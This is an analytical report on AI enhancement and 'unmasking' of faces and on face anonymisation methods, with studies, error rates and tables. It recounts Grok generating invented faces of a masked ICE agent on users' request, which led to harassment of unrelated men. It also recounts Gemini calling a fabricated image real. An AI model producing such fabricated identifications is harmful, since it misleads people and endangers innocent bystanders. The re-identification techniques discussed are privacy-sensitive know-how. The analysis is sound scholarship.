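The 84.5% result came from a lenient test on artificially damaged images of known people. Some gains are better supported, such as those from Pix2Pix on blurred faces, but that model had trained on exactly the same blur. The evidence for real surveillance pictures is weaker. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a diffusion method that found the right person more often than rival enhancement methods, in tests that included a surveillance collection. Outperforming other enhancement methods is a weaker result than outperforming the untouched photograph, which is the comparison an investigator needs.

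### What forensic guidance says

In January 2026 NIST published a reference document, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing for Facial Recognition*. It doesn't forbid investigators from searching with an enhanced face, and accepts that this may add the right person to the list of candidates. But it calls for "extreme caution" and requires investigators to compare any candidate with the original image before deciding on a possible match. Existing forensic standards already require a final opinion to be based on the original.

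In one of its examples, enhancement made a search worse. A search using the original frame from a security camera returned the right person's police portrait, though with a low score. After software enlarged and sharpened the frame, the search no longer returned the portrait. The sharpening had changed the shape of his mouth and added detail and colour around his eyes and mouth. The document also warns that strangers may score highly against an enhanced face, and that the enhancement model's training data may alter a person's apparent age or racial features.

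Checking candidates against the original photograph protects against confirming a stranger who looks like a match only because of the enhancement. It doesn't help if the right person has dropped off the candidate list, because nobody will compare him with the photograph. Investigators can reduce that risk by also searching with the original. An enhanced version can't support an opinion about identity if the original is too poor to support one.

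The document is advice with limited legal weight. According to NIST's *Facial & Iris Identification Subcommittee*, OSAC, the forensic standards body that NIST administers, endorses only its technical guidance documents and the standards on its registry.

### The enhanced picture after the killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead at Utah Valley University. The next day the FBI released grainy security camera pictures of a "person of interest" in a cap and sunglasses and asked the public for help. Social media users who found the pictures too blurry ran them through AI tools, including X's chatbot Grok.

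The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one AI-enhanced version of the FBI's picture as a "much clearer image of the suspect". DW's *Fact check* (2025) compared the two and found that the enhanced version gave the man a watch, smooth and waxy skin, and a meaningless symbol on his cap, and put a person in black trousers behind him. According to CBS News, the office later added a warning that the photograph seemed to be AI-enhanced. An AI-generated video from an account with more than two million followers also smoothed the man's features, and users reposted it thousands of times.

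On 12 September the authorities announced an arrest and released a portrait of the suspect, a 22-year-old man whom prosecutors charged with aggravated murder. Users compared it with the AI picture and concluded from differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure that the FBI had the wrong man. But the software had drawn those features, so the mismatch was no evidence about who the man in the FBI's recording was.

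## Can generative AI show the face behind a mask?

On 7 January 2026, a masked US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old woman, in Minneapolis. Users on X uploaded frames from bystanders' videos of the shooting and asked the chatbot Grok to remove the agent's mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Grok then generated pictures of an unmasked man. In the most common picture, he pointed with one hand and held a phone in the other. Other versions showed him smiling, or with both hands on the phone. *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (Gizmodo, 2026) reports that some of these pictures drew over a million views in a single post.

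People soon attached the name Steve Grove to the invented face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) describes the anger directed at at least two men of that name, neither of whom had any link to the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He had never been to Minnesota and said he had 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) reports that he received thousands of hostile posts, including one that urged people to find his address. News organisations named a different man, based on video, official statements and court records of an earlier incident.

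Nobody has established how the name became attached to the picture. The disinformation researcher Renée DiResta told the publisher that users had probably put the invented face into a reverse image search, which returned "Steve Grove". This fits Tuquero's observation that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the pictures. Gizmodo suggests that the name may instead have come from the newspaper's publisher. If DiResta is right, the search engine worked as intended and found a real person who looked like the invented face. A collection of millions of photographs nearly always contains such a person, which is also why large galleries produce false matches.

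### The activists who draw faces and search for them

An activist project had already used this method for months. In 2025 Dominick Skinner, who lives in the Netherlands and runs a website called the ICE List, said that his group could use AI to reveal a masked officer's face if at least 35% of it was visible. According to Ng's *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?*, a model that Skinner declined to name generates an estimate of the face from screenshots of arrest videos. Volunteers then put the images into search engines such as PimEyes, which looks for similar faces among millions of photographs from the web and often turns up social media profiles. Skinner estimated that the group had named at least 20 masked officials this way.

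He says about 60% of the results lead to the wrong person. Volunteers check the matches in some other way before publishing a name, and ICE did not comment on the accuracy of the list. The error rate among published names depends on how well the volunteers' check works, which no outsider has measured. Suppose 100 searches produce 40 right names and 60 wrong ones, and the volunteers keep every right name and catch nine in ten of the wrong ones. They would publish 46 names, six of which (13%) would belong to the wrong people.

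The 35% figure is a believable estimate of how much of a face is needed to identify someone. The best algorithm in NIST's mask tests worked with slightly less, but it compared the masked photograph directly with a portrait, without generating the hidden part of the face. Skinner's successes, if real, could likewise come from the eyes and forehead visible in the screenshots. Names he added to his list later are even weaker evidence for the method, because he has since had another source. Manríquez (2026) reports that in January 2026 a Department of Homeland Security employee gave Skinner the personal details of roughly 4,500 ICE and Border Patrol staff.

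### Cooper and Farid's experiment

The Minneapolis case led Cooper and Farid (2026) to measure how closely commercial image generators reproduce a covered face. The third version of their paper, dated 4 December 2026, uses three sets of photographs. One has a single picture of each of 400 people, half of them women and 100 from each of four racial groups. Another has two good frontal pictures of each of 100 people, taken in different places and lighting. The last pairs a press photograph of each of 91 US senators in a real mask with an official portrait without one. The first version also had a set of lookalikes.

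To simulate masks, the researchers cut off the lower half of the 400 faces at the bridge of the nose, then asked ChatGPT and Gemini to return the full face. Grok had no programming interface for editing pictures, so they used its website and gave it only 80 of the faces. For the real masks, they asked ChatGPT and Gemini to reconstruct the features beneath each senator's mask. ArcFace then compared every result with a real photograph of the person.

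| Pictures compared | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two photographs of the same person | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Different people of the same sex and race | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Lower half removed, ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Lower half removed, Grok | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Lower half removed, Gemini | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Real mask, ChatGPT | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Real mask, Gemini | 0.37 | 0.09 |

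These averages have barely changed since the first version, in which Gemini averaged 0.38 for real masks and the lookalikes averaged 0.15. The third version adds a table of error rates and a check with a second recogniser, AdaFace. It uses sex and race only to pair strangers who share both, and reports no separate results for women and men or for the four racial groups. That is a pity after the trouble with PULSE, because a generator that draws some groups' faces less accurately would expose those groups to more false accusations.

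The generators had one advantage in the tests with simulated masks, because each generated image was compared with the photograph it was made from. The pose, lighting and expression of the eyes therefore matched. For the senators, the comparison portrait was taken on another occasion, and Gemini's average score fell from 0.52 to 0.37.

ChatGPT's average rose instead, from 0.34 to 0.41. Cooper and Farid mention two things that could help with real masks. A well-fitting mask reveals some of the shape of the nose and chin, whereas the cut removed everything below the eyes. The senators are famous too, so the generators may have been trained on their pictures. If ChatGPT had learned some senators' faces much better than others, that would also explain why its scores varied so widely, but the paper doesn't test this.

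### What a score of 0.4 is worth in a search

The unmasked pictures clearly keep some information about who the person is. A random photo would score around 0.04, and even the lookalikes averaged only 0.15. Gizmodo was therefore too harsh when it called an unmasked picture about as useful as a random photo from the internet.

Whether the unmasked faces are close enough to identify someone depends on the search. Cooper and Farid set five thresholds, each accepting a given share of strangers as matches, and counted how many of the senators' unmasked faces failed to match their own portraits.

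| Strangers accepted | Senators missed, ArcFace | Senators missed, AdaFace |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 52.3% | 44.5% |

With two ordinary photographs of the same person, the miss rate at the strictest threshold was about 0.005% for ArcFace and 0.001% for AdaFace.

An investigator with 20 candidates could use the threshold of 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the 19 wrong candidates matched would be about 2%, and the right one would match about five times in six. In a gallery of a million people, even with the strictest threshold, one stranger would match on average, and the right person would fail to match about half the time.

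The average scores don't determine these rates, because each search depends on the score of one particular generated image and on whether any stranger scores higher. Scores can vary widely even when the same generator works from the same photograph. When Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54, with an average of 0.42. Gemini's 100 attempts ranged from 0.21 to 0.36, with an average of 0.28.

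If strangers' scores follow a bell curve with the average and standard deviation in the paper, the share of strangers who outscore a drawing with similarity $s$ is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-0.04}{0.08}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. Applied to the best and worst drawings of the senator, this gives very different searches.

| Drawing | Similarity to the senator | Strangers ahead of him or her in a gallery of one million |
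|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT, best | 0.54 | 0 |
| ChatGPT, worst | 0.29 | about 900 |
| Gemini, best | 0.36 | about 30 |
| Gemini, worst | 0.21 | about 17,000 |

The person who asks for the drawing can't choose the best one, because that would take a photograph of the real face.

All of these error rates are probably too low. If the eight groups of the same sex and race are equal in size, the 400 faces form only 9,800 pairs of strangers within those groups, too few to measure a false match rate of one in a million. The strict thresholds come from extending a fitted bell curve far beyond the data. Such a curve underestimates the number of close matches in real populations, which include brothers, cousins and lookalikes.

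The thresholds come from pairs of real photographs, and the paper also doesn't compare the drawn faces with portraits of the wrong people. Strangers' scores may rise too, as with enhanced photographs, which would mean more false matches than the thresholds were set to allow. This error matters most to someone like Steven Grove, and it would be easy to measure by comparing each unmasked senator with the other 90 portraits.

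### Does drawing the lower face add anything?

The upper half of a face identifies people rather well by itself, so an unmasked picture could score 0.4 even if its mouth and chin were entirely invented. To test whether unmasking helps, one would check whether the unmasked picture matches the portrait better than the masked photograph does. Cooper and Farid had both photographs of all 91 senators, but even the third version of their paper doesn't include this comparison. Their experiment shows that unmasked pictures match much worse than ordinary photographs, but it can't show whether unmasking improved the match, worsened it or made no difference.

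They set aside recognisers built for masked faces because these need a database of known people, whereas the man in a case like Minneapolis is unknown. But an AI-drawn face also needs a database before it can lead to a name, which is why Skinner's volunteers need PimEyes. The volunteers could submit the masked frame to the same search. Drawing the face first would help in practice only if the search engine failed to detect masked faces or handled them badly, because users of a public website can't retrain it to fix those problems.

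An older experiment gives a rough idea of what the direct comparison might look like. In *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (Damer, Grebe and colleagues, 2020), 24 people filmed themselves at home with and without their own masks, on three different days. The researchers used ArcFace to compare the masked frames with bare-faced ones, without generating the hidden part of the face. The software found no usable face in 4.8% of the masked frames. Among the rest, ArcFace missed 4.9% of true matches at a threshold that accepts one stranger in 100, and 5.2% at one in 1,000. Together, the two kinds of failure total about 9.4% and 9.8%.

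For the unmasked senators the corresponding figures were 8.1% and 17.3%. The two methods perform about equally at the loose threshold, and the direct comparison does better at the stricter one. At one in 100,000, ArcFace missed 40.7% of the unmasked senators, while the best algorithm in NIST's 2020 tests missed 2.4% of travellers in ordinary drawn masks. These comparisons are not conclusive, because Damer's volunteers sat in front of a webcam in their own homes, which is much easier than matching a press photograph, and NIST tested a different algorithm from ArcFace. But there is no sign in these results that a commercial generator improves on the masked photograph.

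A small study, *Regional Complementarity and Learned Weighting for Occluded Face Verification* (November 2026), points to the same conclusion. On real masked faces, a recogniser that used only the region around the eyes reached an average AUC of 0.92, against 0.89 for one that used the whole face. With nine people in the test, a gap of this size could be chance.

### Programs built to remove masks

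Researchers have made the missing comparison for programs trained specifically to fill in covered faces. Yang (2024), in *Face Mask Removal with Region-attentive Face Inpainting*, drew masks and scarves of five kinds on nearly 197,000 celebrity photographs. One network finds the mask, and a second, trained on pairs of masked and bare faces, draws what might be under it. The program then combines the two pictures:

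$$I_{\text{new}}=(1-M)\,I_{\text{masked}}+M\,I_{\text{drawn}},$$

where $M$ is 1 for pixels under the mask and 0 elsewhere. The eyes and forehead in the result are therefore the original pixels, and only the covered part is new.

Mathai, Masi and AbdAlmageed (2019), in *Does Generative Face Completion Help Face Recognition?*, placed realistic three-dimensional hands, sunglasses, microphones and caps, but not masks, on faces and had a network fill in what these covered. They then tested whether two recognisers could tell if each of 6,000 pairs of photographs showed the same person. The table gives the accuracy in some of these tests.

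| Test | Recogniser | Uncovered | Covered | Filled in |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yang, masks | ArcFace | 76.4% | 70.0% | 73.9% |
| Yang, masks | MobileFaceNet | 77.6% | 68.3% | 75.7% |
| Mathai and colleagues, hands | VGGFace2 | 98.3% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Mathai and colleagues, sunglasses | VGGFace2 | 98.3% | 92.9% | 95.1% |
| Mathai and colleagues, cap | VGGFace2 | 98.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| Mathai and colleagues, cap | ResFace101 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 93.6% |

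Filling in the covered part of the face usually helped. In Yang's test, it recovered about 60% of the accuracy ArcFace had lost to the masks and nearly 80% of what MobileFaceNet had lost. Randhawa, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations for Masked Facial Recovery*, also report that their unmasking program improved verification. With caps, filling in helped one recogniser slightly and made the other worse. Mathai and colleagues suggest that their training examples may not have suited coverings at the edge of the face, or that too much of the face was missing.

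These gains could come from removing the covering, even if the programs guessed the hidden features wrongly. None of the recognisers had been adapted to coverings, so a mask or a hand distorted their embeddings. Painting any ordinary mouth over it removes that distortion. A useful control would give everybody the same average mouth and chin. If accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come entirely from removing the covering.

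Filling in the hidden part of a face can also make recognition less accurate. In *Masked Face Recognition with Generative-to-Discriminative Representations*, Ge, Guo and colleagues (2024) combined four recognisers with four filling-in programs and tested them on drawn masks. One pairing was less accurate than the same recogniser on the masked pictures. They then took the internal numbers from which a filling-in network draws its picture and trained a second network to turn those into an embedding. The complete system judged 97.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 57.1% without the second network and 50% for guessing. The numbers a model uses to draw a plausible face are evidently poor for telling people apart without further training.

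The systems were much less accurate on real masks than on drawn ones. On photographs of people in real masks, the accuracy of Ge and colleagues' system fell to 79.2%, and that of VGGFace2 fell from 91.5% to 72.2%. The photographs themselves were also more difficult, so the masks account for only part of the drop. Yang's gains were measured on drawn masks of the same kinds that the program had trained on, so they might be smaller in the street.

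If a drawing is going to take part in a search, it makes sense to use several drawings and to keep the masked photograph among them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MoDE*, built a system on this principle. A diffusion model draws a number of different faces that fit the visible part. A recogniser compares each of them, and the original masked picture, with everyone in the gallery. Another network looks at all the embeddings and decides how far to trust each picture, and the final score for a person is the weighted sum

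$$S=\sum_{i=0}^{n}w_i\,s_i,$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the masked photograph, the other $s_i$ are those of the drawings, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

Suppose the masked photograph scores 0.45 with the right person and 0.30 with a stranger. Three AI reconstructions of the face score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40 with the right person, and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.30 with the stranger. Someone who generated only the second reconstruction would identify the wrong person. If the masked photograph has a weight of 0.55 and each reconstruction 0.15, the right person scores 0.43 overall and the stranger 0.35. Fan and colleagues report better recognition than with the rival methods they tested, but they warn that a reconstruction may look convincing while its identity remains ambiguous. Their system returns a ranking of people in a gallery, whereas people who asked Grok for the agent's face got a single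 picture, with no indication of how much another might differ.

### Would a better generator solve the problem?

The Gemini model in Cooper and Farid's experiment dates from 2025, and they accept that later models may reconstruct faces more accurately. But they argue that the main obstacle is inherent in the task, because a generator can only make a statistical guess at the hidden part of a face.

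The reply has some merit, because part of the error may be unrelated to the mask. A commercial generator usually redraws the whole picture, including the parts it was supposed to leave unchanged. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tested the same Gemini model on ordinary edits, such as a change of hair or pose, with the whole face in view. Face similarity still fell by 22% on one collection, the smallest fall of any model there.

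OpenAI's generators seem to lose more of the likeness. In *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), faces that GPT had edited with nothing hidden scored only 0.39 for similarity to the originals. In a large collection of GPT edits, *UnicEdit-10M* (2025) found an average ArcFace similarity of 0.30 between the edited portraits and their sources, and in one example the edit had changed a woman's apparent ethnicity. ChatGPT's 0.34 for half-hidden faces is in the same range. The models and edits differed between these studies, but much of ChatGPT's shortfall seems to come from redrawing the eyes and forehead. When *PRIVATEEDIT* hid the identifying parts of the face and had GPT reconstruct it, the score dropped to 0.12, which suggests that most of the similarity comes from the parts of the face the generator is given.

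Better models could largely fix the redrawing problem, and so could pasting the original pixels back over the drawing, as Yang's program does. Scores would rise, perhaps by a lot, but only because the visible half of the face would no longer be damaged.

The eyes and forehead give some information about the hidden half of a face, since they reflect age, sex, ancestry and weight, and a better model can use these links more fully. It will still get other details wrong, because training on other people's faces can't supply information about this face that is missing from the picture. A scar on the chin or a missing tooth, for example, usually leaves no trace above a mask.

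A generator can get past this limit if it was trained on photographs of the person. If a masked senator appears in hundreds of its training photographs, a model may recognise him from his eyes and reproduce his real chin. Larger models may do this more often, and tests on famous people will then make unmasking look more accurate than it is for an unknown officer. As with Revelio's final portraits, even an accurate chin would not be independent evidence of the person's identity.

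Mistakes are also harder to notice when the generated face looks more realistic. When Gizmodo showed Gemini one of the invented pictures from Minneapolis and asked whether AI had made it, Gemini answered that it was probably a real photograph.

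## Which ways of hiding a face withstand recognition and reconstruction?

The surest way to hide a face is to delete its pixels and publish nothing computed from them. A solid box does this, and so does software that draws a new face without using the original. An image generator can't then recover the real features, because the photograph holds no trace of them. Averaging, noise and disguises all retain something of the original face, so their protection depends on how much they retain. Even after complete deletion, the rest of the photograph may still identify the person.

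### What a black box leaves in the picture

*Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether software can identify people with a black box over the whole head. The researchers used Flickr albums of about 600 people at events such as weddings and conferences, with around ten named photographs of each person. Neural networks extracted features from the head, the body and the whole scene, and a classifier learned to match those features to names. The researchers then blacked out every head, in both the named and unnamed photographs, and used networks trained on such pictures.

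| Heads in the photographs | Named photographs from the same event | Named photographs from a different day |
|---|---:|---:|
| All visible | 86.4% | 51.1% |
| All blacked out | 71.3% | 23.9% |

Always guessing the most photographed person would be right about 0.8% of the time for the same event and 2% for a different day. People at a single event wear the same clothes and stand in front of the same background, so the box makes little difference. On another day most of this has changed, but the system still identified almost a quarter of the people correctly. Build, favourite clothes and familiar surroundings may all have helped.

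The other photographs available to the attacker can matter more than whether the head is covered. With named photographs from the same event, the system recognised people with blacked-out heads more often than it recognised visible people when its named photographs came from a different day. Oh and colleagues conclude that people protect themselves better by making sure no named photographs of the event exist than by covering their heads in every photograph.

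Blacking out a person's head in only one photograph works especially badly when other photographs in the same album show it. A recogniser that used named photographs from a different day for reference, and processed one picture at a time, identified 15% of the blacked-out people. Accuracy rose to 39% when the system could also use unnamed photographs from the same album with the heads visible, because it could match the covered person to one of these by their clothes and then recognise the face there.

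In the same experiment, blurring people's heads hid their identity less well than covering them with a black box. Working from one picture at a time, the recogniser was tested on pictures from a different day. It identified 47.4% of people with a visible head, 28.8% of those with a blurred head and 14.7% of those with a head covered by a black box. The researchers chose the blur to resemble YouTube's.

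All of these were closed-set tests, and a search of the whole population would succeed far less often. But the networks used a design from 2012, and current ones would probably extract more from the body and clothes. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) examines newer networks that recognise people by their bodies over longer periods. These networks also use the face when it is visible, especially in difficult searches. A box over the face therefore removes some of the evidence they would use but leaves the body.

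These results are hard to square with a claim in *PRIVATEEDIT*. This system lets people use online image editors without uploading their faces. A program on the user's phone blacks out the inner part of the face, the online service edits the rest, and the phone pastes the original face back. The paper states that the masked picture contains no information about facial identity:

$$I(\text{identity};\text{masked picture})=0 .$$

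The equation follows from the assumption that only the masked region contains identity information, but the paper's measurements contradict this. With the region fully masked, AI models still judged a person's sex with an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.89 when only 60% of it was masked. A face embedding normally reveals sex too, so the masked picture and the embedding must share some information. If half the candidates are men and half are women, knowing the person's sex halves the list.

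The claim is more reasonable if it means only that the online service never receives the features it would need to compute an ordinary face embedding. *PRIVATEEDIT* says its protection doesn't cover tattoos, visible text, landmarks or other clues outside the face, so a picture may be safe from a face search while a colleague can still easily recognise the person in it.

Hiding such clues takes more than a face detector. *VeilLens* (2026) has a model list objects that could identify someone, such as a readable name badge, a hospital wristband or a company logo, and describe a neutral replacement for each, such as a blank badge. This is sensible, but an ordinary coat can also identify someone if another photograph shows them wearing it.

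A box also removes the expression, gaze direction and everything else about the face. Newton and colleagues considered the result of limited use, and Hao and colleagues say that publishers rarely fill faces with a flat colour because it looks unpleasant, especially in a crowd. The loss matters little for some purposes. In *Privacy Blur*, boxes over faces barely affected a model that sorted everyday photographs into categories. But a documentary about a witness needs a face that viewers can bear to look at for an hour, and a study of emotions needs visible expressions.

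### Averaging ten faces into one

Newton and colleagues developed k-same to keep some facial detail while limiting how often anyone can identify the person. The method applies k-anonymity, the principle that each published record should fit at least $k$ people equally well.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish 100 portraits, each of a different patient, with $k=10$. The software takes one portrait and finds the nine most similar to it. It averages the ten pixel by pixel and publishes the average in place of each of them. Then it sets these ten aside and repeats the process with the remaining 90. After ten rounds, the hospital has published ten different pictures, each ten times.

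An attacker who has all the original portraits can repeat the calculation and work out which ten patients are behind a published picture. But the ten copies are identical, so no recogniser, however well trained, can match them to the patients with better than 1 in 10 accuracy on average. Naming Anna for all ten copies gets one right, and guessing at random also gets one right on average.

The number of portraits should be a multiple of $k$. In the version Hao and colleagues describe, the last group consists of whatever portraits are left, so 95 portraits would end with a group of five, and the limit for those patients would be 1 in 5.

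Even when the limit holds, the attacker has narrowed the search from 100 people to ten. If the caption mentions Dublin and only one of the ten lives there, the picture is no longer anonymous. The attacker also learns anything that is true of all ten, such as the fact that the patient is an elderly man.

The guarantee fails if one person appears in several of the original photographs. Photographs of the same person tend to look alike, so the software is likely to group them together. If six of the ten photographs in a group show Anna, an attacker who always names Anna is right 60% of the time. If all ten show her, the average is a slightly blurred portrait of Anna, and the attacker is always right.

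Spreading Anna's photographs across groups can also reveal her identity. Suppose one portrait of her is grouped with nine strangers and another with nine different strangers. If the attacker knows that the two published pictures show the same person, perhaps because they come from one patient's file, he can name Anna with certainty, because she is the only person in both groups. Each picture on its own would have allowed only a 1 in 10 guess.

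Hao and colleagues used $k=10$ on a collection with many photographs of each celebrity, and note that the guarantee may not hold for such a collection. The networks they trained identified only 5% to 6% of the averaged faces, below the 10% limit that the guarantee would have set. This is encouraging, but a different recogniser might identify more, whereas the guarantee would have applied to every possible recogniser.

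Simple averaging produces blurry faces and works poorly when heads are turned in different directions. *k-Same-Net* (2019) instead uses a neural network to combine the features of several people into a sharp artificial face. Its formal guarantee covers a closed set of people, so it suits a finished collection better than a street camera that records new passers-by.

### Adding noise to the blocks

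Pixelation gives the same result each time, so an attacker can pixelate a gallery of known faces and compare them with the obscured one. *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy* (Fan, 2018) proposed DP-Pix, which adds random noise to every block. The noise makes the comparison less reliable, and a formal privacy guarantee determines how much is added.

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can reveal about a small change in the original data. For DP-Pix, two images count as neighbours if they differ in at most $m$ pixels. For any two neighbours $I_1$ and $I_2$ and any possible published picture $O$, the method $A$ must satisfy

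$$\Pr[A(I_1)=O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(I_2)=O].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the published picture can be at most 1.65 times as likely for one neighbour as for the other. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stricter limit.

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest change that $m$ pixels can cause. Each pixel can change by up to 255 grey levels, and a block of $b$ by $b$ pixels divides the change by $b^2$. DP-Pix therefore draws its noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with an average size of

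$$\frac{255\,m}{b^2\,\varepsilon}.$$

For blocks 16 pixels wide, $m=16$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is about 32 grey levels. Without pixelation it would be 8,160, which would destroy almost all of a picture with only 256 levels.

Fan tested the method on the same 40 AT&T faces that McPherson and colleagues had used. The attacker trained a neural network on noisy pictures labelled with the correct names, then tried to identify new noisy pictures.

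| Protection, with 16-pixel blocks | Average size of the noise, in grey levels | Faces identified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pixelation alone | 0 | 96.25% |
| DP-Pix, ε = 1 | 16 | 77.5% |
| DP-Pix, ε = 0.5 | 32 | 43.75% |
| DP-Pix, ε = 0.3 | 53 | 18.75% |
| DP-Pix, ε = 0.1 | 159 | 3.75% |
| Random guessing | – | 2.5% |

At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the network still identified faces more than 17 times as often as guessing would. The guarantee still holds, because it only covers changes to 16 pixels. It stops an attacker from telling whether the person had a small feature such as a mole. But two people's portraits can differ in nearly all of their 10,304 pixels, and the permitted ratio grows by a factor of 1.65 for every further 16 pixels. For a whole portrait it reaches $e^{322}$, a 140-digit number, which is effectively no limit.

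The small differences between portraits add up across blocks. Suppose an attacker has the original portraits of two people, which differ by 20 grey levels in each of the 42 blocks. By a rough calculation, one noisy block typically makes the right person only about 1.2 times as likely as the other, but all 42 together make the right person roughly 900 times as likely.

The owner of the pictures can set $m$ higher, but the noise grows in proportion. Fan gives the size of the eye region in these portraits as about 120 pixels. Hiding a change of that size at $\varepsilon=0.5$ takes noise averaging 239 grey levels, almost the full range from black to white. Hiding a change to the whole portrait would take about 20,500 grey levels, which would make the published blocks practically random, and a black box would then protect the face just as well.

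The figures in the table may also understate the risk. The attacker trained on only 320 photographs, but anyone who can run DP-Pix can add fresh noise to each photograph many times and train on all the copies. In video, if the software draws new noise for every frame while the person sits still, averaging 100 frames also reduces the noise to about a tenth. Fan leaves video sequences to future work.

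Moderate noise leaves some pictures usable. In large street scenes, viewers could still make out the street and count the pedestrians, but a small portrait suffers much more because the same blocks cover a larger share of it. *A Parallel Region-Adaptive Differential Privacy Framework for Image Pixelization* (Liu, 2025) varies the block size and the noise with the complexity of each region, but says that preserving useful detail remains a challenge for this kind of method. *LDP-Slicing* (Cao, Li and He) attributes the damage to how earlier methods represent the image, and splits the image into layers of binary digits before randomising it. A better representation can reduce the damage, but anyone relying on a differential privacy guarantee still has to check whether it covers a few pixels, a whole picture or every picture of a person.

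### Drawing a different face

DeepPrivacy, from 2019, cuts out the face and has a generator fill the hole with a new one, using the rest of the picture and information about the pose. The generator never receives the original facial pixels, so the new face can only reflect what the surroundings and the pose reveal. DeepPrivacy2 works at a higher resolution and produces more realistic results. CIAGAN also uses the background and facial landmarks, and lets the user choose the invented identity, so a person in a video can have the same new face in every frame.

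Other methods deliberately keep more of the original face. In *Examining StyleGAN as a Utility-Preserving Face De-identification Method*, Moosavi Khorzooghi and Nilizadeh (2022) mixed each real face with an imaginary one. StyleGAN draws a face in 18 steps, from coarse features such as pose to fine detail. They took the first few steps from the real face and the rest from the imaginary one.

Using more steps from the real face preserved attributes such as expression better, but also preserved more of the identity. Volunteers recognised people more easily in the version with six real steps than in DeepPrivacy's pictures. Across all the methods tested, they thought sex was preserved best and naturalness worst. Image generators have improved a lot since, so naturalness is probably a smaller problem now.

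In *Beyond Inference Intervention*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to separate identity from everything else in a photograph. Their system, ID²Face, trains on two photographs of the same person. It takes the positions of the facial features from the first photograph and makes a copy with the face degraded. It then computes an ArcFace embedding from the second photograph and compresses it into an identity code. A diffusion model has to reproduce the first photograph from the feature positions, the degraded copy and the code. Since the degraded copy holds little reliable information about identity, the model learns to take the identity from the code.

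To disguise someone, the system replaces their code $v$ with a random one, $r$, after removing the part of $r$ that points in the same direction as $v$:

$$u=r-\frac{r\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v .$$

With only two numbers per code, the real code $v=(3,4)$ and the random code $r=(5,0)$ give the new code $u=(3.2,-2.4)$. The new code is at right angles to the real one, because $3\times3.2-4\times2.4=0$. Without this correction, a random code could by chance lie close to the real one, and the new face might then resemble the person.

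When ArcFace searched for the original people, it never ranked the right one first. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the system uses ArcFace during training to define identity. Two other recognisers, AdaFace and TopoFR, ranked the right person first for about 0.4% of the faces in one collection and 1.2% in another. If the second collection held all 5,000 test pictures, 1.2% would be 60 times the rate expected from random guessing.

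The degraded input was essential. When the researchers left the face intact in that input during training, ArcFace identified 41% of the disguised people, because the model had learned to copy the identity from the picture and rely less on the code. The full system also preserved pose, expression and gaze better than the six other methods it was compared with.

None of these searches involved an informed attacker. G2Face, one of the rival methods, looked nearly as safe as ID²Face, with ArcFace identifying only 1.5% of its disguised faces in the first collection. But after Rosberg and colleagues' model had restored the faces, recognisers could identify nearly everyone whom G2Face had disguised. Until someone tries the same attack on ID²Face, which also starts from a version of the original face, its low scores are evidence that it disguises faces well, but not that the disguise can't be reversed.

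### A disguise that a key can undo

Sometimes the owner of a picture wants to be able to recover the face later. For example, a transport company might disguise everyone in its security footage but let the police see a suspect. G2Face makes this possible by hiding the original face in the data of the disguised picture. It needs no key, so anyone with the software can recover the face.

In *Secure and Reversible Face Anonymization with Diffusion Models*, Labarbarie, Itier and Puech (2025) add a secret key. Their diffusion model has no randomness in its steps and can also run in reverse, turning a picture into the noise that would produce it. This noise consists of 12,288 numbers for each face, and the key determines which of them change sign.

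If four of the numbers are 0.8, −1.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and the key reverses the signs of the first, third and fourth, they become −0.8, −1.3, −0.2 and 0.5. The new numbers are still ordinary noise, so the model turns them into a realistic but different face. The system changes only the numbers for the face region and keeps the hair, pose and background. Someone with the key converts the disguised picture back to noise and reverses the same three signs to recover the original numbers. A wrong key reverses different signs and produces another realistic face instead of the original.

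The researchers tested the system on 1,600 pairs of news photographs. They disguised one photograph in each pair and compared it with the other, using a threshold that wrongly matched at most one in 1,000 pairs showing different people.

| Recogniser | Clear face, matched | Disguised face, matched | Recovered face, matched |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ArcFace | 99.06% | 0.56% | 70.5% |
| AdaFace | 99.62% | 0.49% | 70.2% |
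| FaceNet | 90.96% | 0.28% | 38.8% |

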